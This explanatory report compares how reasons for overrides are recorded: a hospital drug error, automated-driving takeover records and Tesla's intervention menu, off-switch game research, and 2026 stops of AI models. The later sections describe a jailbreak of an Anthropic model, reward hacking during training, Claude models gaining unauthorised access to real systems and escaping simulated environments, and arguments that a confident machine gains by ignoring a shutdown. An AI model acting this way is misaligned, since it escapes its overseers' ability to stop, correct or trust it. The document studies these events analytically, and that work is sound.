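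Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets conditions for hospitals, visited ten months later after a complaint. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) reports that the cabinet's event record showed an order for Versed entered at 2:47 p.m. and approved by the pharmacy at 2:49. Versed had therefore been available under the patient's name for ten minutes when Vaught withdrew 10 milligrams of vecuronium by override at 2:59. The inspectors published no reason for the override.

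The record of the injection was much worse. Nobody entered the injection in the patient's chart, and Vaught said a manager had told her the new computer system would record it. The hospital could not establish exactly when she gave the drug or how much she gave.

### What Vaught believed

The best evidence of what Vaught believed is the writing on a plastic bag. She told the inspectors that she had put the vial in the bag before leaving for the scanning room and had written "Versed" and the dose on it. The bag the inspectors saw was marked "Versed" in pink ink, and the vial inside was labelled vecuronium, with a warning that it was a paralysing agent. If Vaught wrote the label when she said she did, it recorded her belief before anyone knew the outcome. She also said that she reached the scanning room after the team had restarted Murphey's heart, then told a doctor she had given Versed, and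 learned of the error only when another nurse told her the drug was vecuronium.

Vaught's choice of vecuronium was a slip, because she meant to choose Versed. Injecting it was a mistake, because she believed the syringe held Versed. She used the override deliberately, to get a drug she thought the cabinet was failing to offer. An override entry that included the name of the drug she wanted might have exposed the mismatch before she left the cabinet, but a menu choice such as "urgent" or "not listed" would not have.

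It is less clear what she made of the warning signs. Vecuronium comes as a powder that the nurse must mix with liquid, and Versed does not. Court TV (2022) reported a state investigator's testimony that cabinet records showed she had taken out Versed six times before. Vaught told another investigator that the difference between the drugs did not register with her at the time. But ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) reports that she also told investigators she had attributed the powder to a substitute product, bought because of a drug shortage.

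These explanations are consistent if she thought of the shortage only afterwards, while trying to make sense of what she had done. If she thought of it at the cabinet, she had noticed something odd and explained it away. The difference matters to any judgment of her conduct, and interviews held ten or eleven months later were a poor way to establish when she thought of it.

### How each side read the override

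Vaught's trial began in March 2022 on charges of reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. Fortune (2022) reported that both sides accepted that her errors were unintentional. They disagreed about what the override and the missed warnings implied.

Prosecutors called the override reckless and based the homicide charge partly on it. The cabinet's screen had shown a warning that overrides were for urgent orders, and the vial's cap had another warning. Prosecutor Chad Jackson told the jury that Vaught had many chances to pay attention, according to the healthcare research company Advisory Board (2022).

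The defence said that overriding was routine. Vaught had told the state nursing board that nurses could not get a bag of fluids without an override, and that Vanderbilt had instructed them to use overrides to get around delays after a computer upgrade. Two nurses, one of them called by the prosecution, gave evidence that supported her account of the delays. However, the hospital's medication safety officer testified that staff had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks before, according to a case summary from the University of Florida (2022). The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) notes that nurses had obtained almost two dozen medicines for Murphey by override in the days before her death. This is good evidence that little could be inferred about a Vanderbilt nurse's state of mind from an override alone.

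Her lawyer, Peter Strianse, also argued that Vaught could not have been reckless if she believed she was giving the right drug. But that belief alone would not rule out recklessness, which the prosecution defined for the jury as consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk of death. A nurse could believe she was holding Versed and still know that it was dangerous not to read the label. The prosecution needed to show that Vaught had recognised that danger. ISMP, which openly took her side, argued that the prosecutors had shown only that she disregarded rules and training.

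The jury convicted her on 25 March 2022 of gross neglect of an impaired adult and of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser charge than reckless homicide. Negligence generally means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, so the verdict is consistent with her account of what she believed. Juries do not publish their reasons, so this jury may not have accepted that account. She lost her nursing licence and received three years' probation.

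Vanderbilt has since removed vecuronium from the drugs available by override, but it left rocuronium, a similar paralysing drug, because a delay in an emergency could also kill. The two largest cabinet makers now offer searches that need more than two letters, according to HealthDay's *Nurse Convicted In Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into Cautionary Tale* (2026). ISMP had received reports, some from before Murphey's death, of other nurses who typed "VE" for Versed and took out vecuronium. These repeated errors suggest a cause beyond one person, as they did when crews at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island cut back cooling.

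### Whether prosecution discourages candour

Vaught told the medical team about the error as soon as she learned of it. She said she also filed a report in the hospital's safety system that afternoon. She later described her actions and thinking to her employer, state investigators and the nursing board. According to ISMP, prosecutors repeatedly presented her admissions to the jury. She had no protection equivalent to Annex 13's restrictions on the use of pilots' statements.

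Vanderbilt was much less open. KFF Health News reported that the hospital did not tell regulators about the error, as the law required, and that the medical examiner was told the death was natural, with no mention of vecuronium. The case came to light through an anonymous tip. The hospital was not punished. A nurse comparing the two outcomes could reasonably conclude that staying silent about an error was safer than reporting it.

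Professional bodies predicted that others would draw this lesson. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses wrote that the verdict would harm honest and prompt reporting (AACN (2022)). A critical care doctor in San Diego told Fortune that a sizeable share of nurses had already changed how they practised.

Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed nurses at one teaching hospital between May and July 2022. The nurses thought the case might make colleagues slower to report errors or more likely to play them down, and one expected reluctance to report even minor errors. Some would no longer accept a spoken order from a doctor, even if waiting for a written one delayed care. One said she would be more cautious about overriding anything, which could lead her to read the label but could also delay an urgent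 drug.

The researchers interviewed only eight volunteers, and measured what nurses feared rather than how many errors they reported. Nurses were already afraid before the verdict. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite a Washington State survey, done after an earlier fatal error, in which nearly a third of nurses were hesitant to report mistakes. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a review of 110 articles, found that fear of the consequences was the barrier mentioned most often. The prospect of punishment therefore probably suppresses some reports, but none of these studies measured how much the Vaught case added to this effect.

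Fear of prosecution seems to persist even where prosecutions are rare. *Towards improved understandings of medical manslaughter* (2026) puts cases against health workers in Britain at fewer than one a year. The paper also says that a court can find a defendant reckless even if they deny knowingly taking a risk. An honest note of what someone believed is therefore useful evidence but not a guaranteed defence.

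Others think the criticism of the verdict went too far. *The Nurse Rodonda Vought Case*, written by a hospital investigator for the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, pointed out that the jurors had heard all the testimony and could consider how often accidents happen in hospitals. ISMP would reply that the defence called only one witness and never properly explained the hospital's own failures.

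Kentucky responded to the case in 2024 with a law that gives health workers immunity from criminal liability for harm caused by mistakes at work. The law has exceptions, including for wilful and malicious acts, so investigators there will still need evidence of what a health worker meant to do.

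## Automated driving: recorded causes of takeovers, and what a learning system can infer from them

A takeover happens when a person takes control back from a system that is driving a car. Drivers do this far more often than pilots shut down engines, so there are many records to compare, as there are for hospital overrides. Companies also use some of these records to train the driving system, so if the recorded reason is wrong, it can mislead an investigator and change how the car drives.

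SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving in the conditions it was built for, although at Level 3 a person must take over when the car signals them to.

Three kinds of record cover different levels of driving automation. A United Nations regulation requires an automatic recorder in cars with a Level 3 lane-keeping system. California collects written reports from companies that test vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. In 2026 Tesla made owners of its Level 2 cars choose a reason on the screen for taking over.

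### The UN recorder: which control the driver used

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane-keeping systems. Under amendments in force since January 2023, every car with such a system must carry a recorder that logs each time the system switches on, switches off or issues a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over.

| Event | Causes the recorder can store |
|---|---|
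| The system switches off | The driver used the off control; steered; pressed the accelerator while holding the wheel; or braked while holding the wheel |
| The system requests a takeover | Planned event; unplanned event; driver unavailable; driver absent or unbuckled; system failure; driver braked; driver accelerated; driver operated the indicator |

The recorder must also store a "reason for the occurrence" for each event, but the reason must come from the same list, so for a driver's override it is the name of a control. If a driver on a motorway brakes with her hands on the wheel, the entry is the same whether she thought a lorry was about to cut in, her passenger felt sick, or her foot slipped.

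The codes explain the car's requests better than they explain the driver's actions. "Driver absent or unbuckled" and "system failure" are real causes that the car can detect with its own sensors, but it has no comparable sensor for what the driver was trying to do.

Other codes cover emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures and lane changes. The clock must be accurate to within one second, and if several entries share a timestamp, the recorder must preserve their order. The order of signals was the main clue at Salem. After a crash, investigators can retrieve at least the last 30 seconds of these entries along with the data from the car's crash recorder. National law may require removing the date, the time and anything that identifies the owner.

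The recorder suits its intended purpose. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, a UN working party agreed that the main aims were to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was in control. Others could use the data to settle liability, but this was not the primary goal. A court could learn from the recorder whether the driver or the system had control at a given second, but not whether the driver had a sensible reason for taking over.

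### California: a free description, seldom used well

California has required companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements since 2014. A disengagement is any switch out of automated driving, whether a person or the system starts it. The former rule in the California Code of Regulations called for a plain-language description that a non-technical person could understand. Each report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) contained:

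- the company, its permit number, the date and the vehicle's identification number
- whether the vehicle could operate without a driver, and whether one was present
- who initiated the disengagement: the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger
- the type of road
- a description of the facts that caused it

This form had room for the driver's purpose and belief, but companies rarely recorded either. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) analysed 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023 in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. They found only 542 distinct descriptions, about 4% of the total, and the rest repeated the same wording.

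The earlier reports were worse. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of 159,840 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2018. Its researchers discarded about 147,000 of them, all from two companies, because those companies described every takeover by a person as "operator takeover", which doesn't give a cause.

Differences between companies also distort the totals. Bosch first appeared in the 2023 data and wrote 137 of that year's 304 distinct descriptions, most of them about problems with controlling the vehicle. Control problems rose from 11% of distinct descriptions in 2022 to 28% in 2023, mainly because Bosch had started reporting, so the rise doesn't show that automated cars became worse at steering and braking.

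The companies also did not agree on what to report. Waymo, the robotaxi company, simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out cases where the simulation showed no harm. This filter removes many false alarms, including those that would show which situations test drivers wrongly believed were dangerous.

Most of the usable descriptions concern the machine. Khan and colleagues sorted them by the part of the driving task that went wrong. The largest group, about 24% of reports with a known cause, involved wrong predictions of what other road users would do. Such a diagnosis is useful to an engineer, but it may not match what the test driver noticed at the time. The driver might have seen only that the car was not slowing down, and the company might have worked out the faulty prediction later from the data.

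People initiated about 86% of the disengagements. Their employers had told them to take over if they had any doubt, so many of these takeovers were precautions. Only two of the 542 distinct descriptions mention a driver who disengaged the system by accident. Accidental disengagements may be that rare among trained drivers, but a company that records every takeover as "operator takeover" would never report one.

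### California's rules since April 2026

The California DMV abolished disengagement reports in regulations adopted on 28 April 2026. The last annual reports covered more than nine million test miles up to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

Companies that test with a driver on board must now report a takeover only if it was a response to a system failure. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines this as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including cases where its performance is merely degraded. The company must give the date, time and coordinates, then describe the underlying causes in plain language using set categories:

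- software or hardware problems
- the actions of other road users
- weather, road surface, traffic or construction
- loss of communication
- other emergencies or collisions

It must report every such failure, regardless of the outcome a simulation predicts, so Waymo's former filter no longer applies. Monthly reporting began on 26 August, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies that sell Level 3 cars to private owners must file similar reports every quarter, but need not give the time, place or vehicle.

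The California DMV explained the change in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It found that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautions and routine takeovers with real failures. That description is fair, since most entries in the data set repeat each other. Counting precautions can also make a company with careful test drivers look worse than one with careless drivers.

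However, the new rule excludes the cases in which the driver's belief matters most. If a test driver takes over because they wrongly think the system has failed (a mistake), or knocks the wheel by accident (a slip), the report omits the event because there was no real failure. The company also decides whether a malfunction occurred, and has some incentive to classify doubtful cases as precautions. American nuclear plants have similar discretion in deciding whether human error was a root cause.

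Another new California report records what an automated vehicle's system detected when it braked, which is something close to recording an operator's belief. When the vehicle brakes hard on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, the company must report the type of object detected, such as another vehicle, or that the system recognised none. An engineer can use this to distinguish correct braking from braking for an object that wasn't there. California has no equivalent requirement for a human driver who brakes.

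### Tesla: a compulsory reason, then none

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so California's reports on automated vehicles do not cover it. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model Y manual, says drivers can override the system whenever they feel "uncomfortable or uncertain" about what it is going to do. They can brake, steer or press a button on the wheel. Discomfort and uncertainty are different reasons for overriding, and for three years Tesla let drivers explain their reason in an optional voice message.

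In late April 2026 Tesla began requiring drivers to give a reason after taking over from Full Self-Driving. Its release note, reproduced in EV Inventory's *Tesla 2026.2 Release Notes*, asked drivers to help improve the system by "selecting an intervention reason on the main screen after taking over". Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reported that the menu had no dismiss button and stayed on the screen, even after the driver had parked, until the driver picked an option or recorded a voice note.

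Tesla changed the options several times. The first menu offered "Preference", "Comfort", "Critical" and "Other". Within days "Navigation" replaced "Other", because owners had no good way to report a wrong route. By June the options were "Navigation", "Parking", "Critical" and "Other", according to Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026). A driver who disliked the car's abrupt braking could have chosen "Comfort" in April but would have had to choose "Other" in June. None of these menus had an option for an accidental takeover.

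Owners soon found ways around the question. Some recorded an empty voice note by tapping the microphone button twice, until Tesla required recordings to last at least three seconds. Others tapped any option to clear the screen. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that its writer sometimes took over to reverse into a parking space for charging, and usually chose "Preference". The article points out that Tesla would read this as a complaint about the driving, when the car did not yet offer that manoeuvre.

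The most harmful false answer was "Critical". Many owners were so annoyed by the menu that they chose it every time, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). Hospital staff also picked whatever cleared the warning, but a doctor who falsely promised to monitor a patient was not reporting an emergency. An engineer searching Tesla's data for near-crashes would have to separate the real ones from false reports by annoyed owners.

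The answers still had some value taken together. Infobae reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had named parking as the main reason for takeovers and announced that FSD would learn where each owner likes to park. A frequent, harmless reason can stand out even if many individual answers are wrong, but a rare and serious one is much easier to miss.

In November 2026 Tesla dropped the menu from FSD version 15, then available to owners in an early-access programme. Teslarati could not establish whether complaints had prompted this. Its writer suggested that Tesla's AI could work out the cause of a takeover by itself. This seems likely for a pothole or a missed turn, since the cameras record both. It is harder to see how video could show that a passenger felt sick, or that the driver wrongly expected a lorry to move.

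If the motorway driver from the earlier example braked because she wrongly thought the lorry was about to cut in, the records would differ as follows.

| Record | Probable entry |
|---|---|
| UN recorder | Override by braking while holding the wheel, and the time |
| California report before 2026 | Takeover by the test driver on a freeway, with the company's description, perhaps only "operator takeover" |
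| California report since 2026 | None, if nothing had malfunctioned |
| Tesla menu, June 2026 | "Critical" or "Other", or a voice note |

Only the voice note could record what she believed. She could say "I thought the lorry was coming over" in a few seconds, without looking away from the road. Electrek criticised the on-screen menu for appearing just when a driver most needs to concentrate.

### What a takeover teaches a learning system

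An engineer who trains a driving system on takeovers has to decide what the system should learn from each one. Suppose a car starts to merge into a small gap on a motorway and the driver brakes. If the merge nearly caused a crash, the system should learn not to merge into gaps like that. If the merge was safe but unpleasant, it should learn to prefer larger gaps when traffic allows, and still take a small one when there is no better choice. If the driver's foot slipped, the system should learn nothing about merging. If the driver had decided to take a different exit, any fault was in the route.

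A system that treated all four as evidence of danger would learn to drive too cautiously and wait at the end of slip roads, while one that treated them all as matters of preference would keep a dangerous habit.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described a simple version of this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside, which earns a larger reward. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and takes it indoors. The robot loses reward each time this happens, so it may learn to stay inside even on dry days, although the person only wanted to keep it dry and didn't object to it carrying boxes.

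Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best available next action, does not acquire this bias in the long run. Sarsa, a related method that estimates value from the action the robot takes next, does acquire it unless a programmer modifies the method. Their solution keeps interruptions from distorting what the robot learns. This suits a stop for rain, but an engineer who applied it to every takeover would also discard the warnings about crashes.

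In *RLIF* (2023), Jianlan Luo and colleagues trained robots using only a penalty whenever a person intervened. Earlier methods usually had the robot copy what the person did after taking over, which works poorly if the person is not very skilled. Luo and colleagues' robots learned from the decision to intervene instead, so they could end up performing better than their supervisors. In tests in simulation and on a real robot arm, the method strongly outperformed those based on copying, especially when the supervisors were poor at the task.

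This is good evidence that people can often recognise a bad action even if they cannot perform a good one. But every intervention carries the same penalty, whatever its reason. A robot under this scheme would learn to avoid actions that were interrupted by a supervisor's slip as strongly as actions that were stopped to prevent a collision. It could also reduce its penalties through any behaviour that made people intervene less, including hiding a problem from them.

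In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), Haoyuan Cai and colleagues assume that a person who objects to an action now would also object to it over the next several time steps. Each takeover therefore yields several training examples, including some about dangerous situations that the car never reached. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, this reduced the amount of human demonstration needed.

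The paper's mathematical analysis shows that choosing the number of steps involves a trade-off. A longer stretch covers more of the risky situations, but some of the assumed objections are more likely to be wrong. Neither this method nor RLIF uses a driver's stated reason for intervening, which could help choose the number of steps. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian would object to driving on until the pedestrian was clear, but one who wanted a gentler approach to a bend might have no objection two seconds later.

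### The off-switch game

Training determines what a system learns from past interventions. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, uses a mathematical model with one machine and one person to study a related question, whether a machine has any reason to accept the next intervention.

The machine is considering an action and does not know how much the person would value the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's only goal is to do what is best for the person.

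*U* is the action's value to the person, and switching off has a value of zero. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is the average of *U* over all the cases it considers possible. If it waits for a person who never errs, each case is worth *U* or zero, whichever is larger, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. The average of these values is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off, and it is greater than both whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

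Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Machine's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act regardless | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability *p* | 0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4 × *p* × 20 | 6 − 14*p* |

An error here means stopping a good action, which forfeits 10, or allowing a bad one, which loses 20. Each extra percentage point of error therefore reduces the value of deferring by 0.14. Deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is still worth 4.6. Deferring is better than switching off only if the error rate *p* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

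In this example, an unreliable person gives the machine a reason to switch itself off, which is fairly harmless. The result is more worrying if the machine assigns a higher probability to the action being good. At a probability of 0.8, acting regardless is worth 4 and deferring is worth 8 − 12*p*. If *p* is more than one third, the machine does better by its own estimates if it ignores the person and goes ahead.

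In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine that is certain about the value of its action gains nothing from deferring to a person, and does worse by deferring if the person sometimes errs. Its incentive to accept a stop therefore depends on it being uncertain about that value and estimating that the person's judgment is reasonably reliable.

Smitha Milli and colleagues later examined human error more closely in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They found that a robot that tries to infer what an imperfect person wants can do better than one that follows every order literally, but that this advantage can disappear if the robot's model of the person omits something they care about. As a compromise, they suggested a robot that errs on the side of obedience.

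Ryan Carey was more cautious in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). He constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the machine's description of human values removed its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of the machine works correctly. These cases are a strong objection to letting a machine's estimate of *p* decide whether the stop button works, though the estimate can still help decide how much to learn from each stop.

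The original model also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Andrew Garber and colleagues, drops this assumption. Even a machine that helps a perfectly rational person may then avoid a shutdown, because it may know something the person does not. Communication never worsens the best result the two can achieve together. But limited communication sometimes makes the machine defer less, since a short message may give it enough information to decide alone. A record of reasons is a form of limited communication, so better records would not necessarily make a machine more willing to stop.

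A modest version of this question already arises with automated cars. The UNECE list includes a code for "reduction or suppression of driver input", used when the car does not fully carry out the driver's commands.

### Estimating how often people err

A log of interventions seems the natural source for the value of *p*, but the share of stops that were mistaken does not give it directly. In the first example, a person who errs 10% of the time would stop 6 of every 60 good actions and 36 of every 40 bad ones. Of those 42 stops, 6 would be mistaken, or 14%.

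If half of all stops turned out to be mistaken, *p* would be 40%, and deferring would still be worth slightly more than switching off. On these figures, a manager would be wrong to conclude from the mistaken stops that the operators' judgment was worthless.

Recorded reasons help engineers decide which stops were mistaken. Suppose they replay 60 takeovers in a simulator and find no danger in 30 of them. If they count all 30 as errors, they get the 40% figure, and deferring is worth only 0.4.

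Now suppose the drivers had left accurate reasons, and 20 of the 30 had wanted a smoother ride or a different parking space. Those 20 had not misjudged any danger, and setting them aside leaves 40 takeovers, 10 of them mistaken. The estimate of *p* falls to about 18%, and the value of deferring rises to about 3.5. With so few cases, the true *p* could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%, but that whole range is below 3/7.

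If those 20 drivers had instead tapped "Critical" to clear the menu, the log would contain 20 claims of danger that the simulation contradicted, and the drivers would appear to be wrong about danger 40% of the time. Careless answers to a compulsory question can make people look less reliable than they are, and a system trained on those answers could learn to give their stops less weight.

Engineers also need to check drivers' reasons against something other than the machine's own predictions. A takeover usually prevents the outcome that would have shown whether it was necessary, and a simulator depends on assumptions about what other drivers would have done. If the simulator uses the same faulty prediction that alarmed the driver, the replay will show no danger and the driver will seem to have erred. When the driver gives a specific reason, such as "I thought the lorry was coming over", an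 engineer can check the video to see whether the lorry had drifted or signalled.

The single figure *p* also combines two kinds of error that affect the value of deferring differently. Let *q* be the chance of stopping a good action and *r* the chance of allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 6 − 6*q* − 8*r*. A test driver who takes over at the slightest doubt might stop half of the good actions and allow none of the bad ones, which makes deferring worth 3. A driver who never stops a good action but allows half of the bad ones makes it worth only 2, even though this driver's log would contain no mistaken takeovers.

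An intervention log can help engineers estimate *q* but not *r*, because a driver who fails to notice a danger makes no entry. To estimate *r*, they would have to examine crashes, near misses and a random sample of ordinary drives in which nobody intervened.

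## AI models stopped or held back in 2026, and the reasons on record

The organisations that stopped or held back AI models in 2026 had hours or weeks to act, whereas a driver taking over from an automated car has seconds and little chance to explain. They left letters, public statements and technical reports, which make it easier to establish what they did, but not always why. The official who decides on a stop, the one who signs the order and the one who explains it to the press may hold different beliefs, and an organisation can choose which reason to publish.

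Four episodes from 2026 involve the US government, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers).

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

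Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts of the next day differ. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details.

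A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, to use either model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it was acting to comply with the order. On 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explained that the withdrawal was worldwide because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

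The government's reasons are harder to establish. Its letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared use by China, Russia or other countries of concern. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly* pointed out that the letter did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon's warning.

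David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a different reason that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*).

The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service might use a jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from Fable 5. But Lutnick didn't mention the jailbreak in his letter, and Sacks, as reported, didn't mention military intelligence in his explanation, so readers have to infer the connection.

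The purpose of the order is also in doubt. As written, it barred foreigners, but not Americans, from using the models. But Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the nationality rule was only a way to take the models offline.

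The law used may explain the mismatch. The legal scholar Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that Congress has not created a federal regime for stopping AI systems. Export law restricts transfers to foreigners, so a department using it has to describe the danger in terms of foreign access, whatever its main worry. Export law is also a strained fit, because Harvard Law Review doubts that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export.

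Axios also reported that Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, so Lutnick's own beliefs may not explain the decision. The same may be true of the person who pressed the button at Chernobyl.

### Whether the danger was real, and how the order ended

Anthropic said on 12 June that the jailbreak had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if everyone had to withdraw a model over so narrow a problem, nearly all new releases would halt.

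By 30 June Anthropic's tests had shown that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the research.

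This is good evidence that the jailbreak had not unlocked a unique danger, but it doesn't establish what officials believed on 12 June. An official said the government had run its own tests. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak, though the basis for that suspicion was unclear. The order may have been a mistake, or a sound response to something still secret. Some critics suspected it was punishment for Anthropic's earlier refusal to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection.

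The terms on which the government lifted the order give some evidence of its concerns. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, after his department had evaluated "diversion risks". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments Anthropic had made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

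Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Government specialists had rejected the company's earlier fixes as inadequate. Users around the world regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, so the remedy dealt with the jailbreak and restored foreign access. This suggests the jailbreak was the main concern, or at least the one officials thought they could fix.

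Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that he gave no criteria for doing so. Anthropic can't easily tell which new facts would lead to another order, because nobody has published a full account of the facts that led to the first.

Four members of the House of Representatives had asked for such an account on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They posed twelve questions, including what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, what technical tests were behind it, whether officials had first asked the company to pause voluntarily, and what would justify restoring access.

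OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, under a less formal arrangement. At the government's request, the company at first limited access to vetted partners, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not optimal. According to Perez, the delay was based on voluntary agreements. A request like this may leave no order to publish or challenge, so the public record can contain even less about the reason.

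### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic had already intervened in its own training twice that year. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes both interventions. They concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Engineers call each task, together with its setting and scoring, an environment. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

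In February, Anthropic staff noticed that the model Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to its answers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before the model learned this behaviour, and changed the training environments to prevent it from recurring.

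This explanation is fuller than most given for stopping a reactor or an engine. It includes the purpose of going back, and it separates what staff saw (the notes and disclaimers) from what they took it to mean (reward hacking), so an engineer who doubts the interpretation can still use the observation.

In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, but did not freeze training as a whole. Teams had been producing environments faster than the company could check them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. During the freeze, staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

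Anthropic also found that human reviewers had overridden its automatic monitors, dismissing flags on some faulty environments as false alarms. Those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. As with hospital alerts, the dismissals would be more informative if reviewers had recorded what they thought the monitor got wrong.

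Anthropic published these explanations about six months after the rollback and four months after the freeze. By then its models had been involved in security incidents, and it had a reason to present its earlier caution favourably. The company suspects its checks on environments prevented worse incidents. To test what could happen without them, it trained a model on 80 environments with known loopholes. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the belief that bad environments are dangerous, but cannot show what those three days of training would have led to.

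### A reason that changed after the pause

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. A testing partner's setup had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. It told Axios that the pauses in training were meant to give it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

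Anthropic's explanation of the danger changed over the following weeks. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. On 31 August it blamed both poor security and the models' own behaviour. In a later assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on "what Claude said it believed".

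The researchers had by then rerun the models from various points in the original records, changing the evidence in front of them, which investigators can't do with a pilot's last flight. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that everything was simulated therefore probably doesn't fully explain its actions. Nisbett and Wilson's job-application study used similar reasoning.

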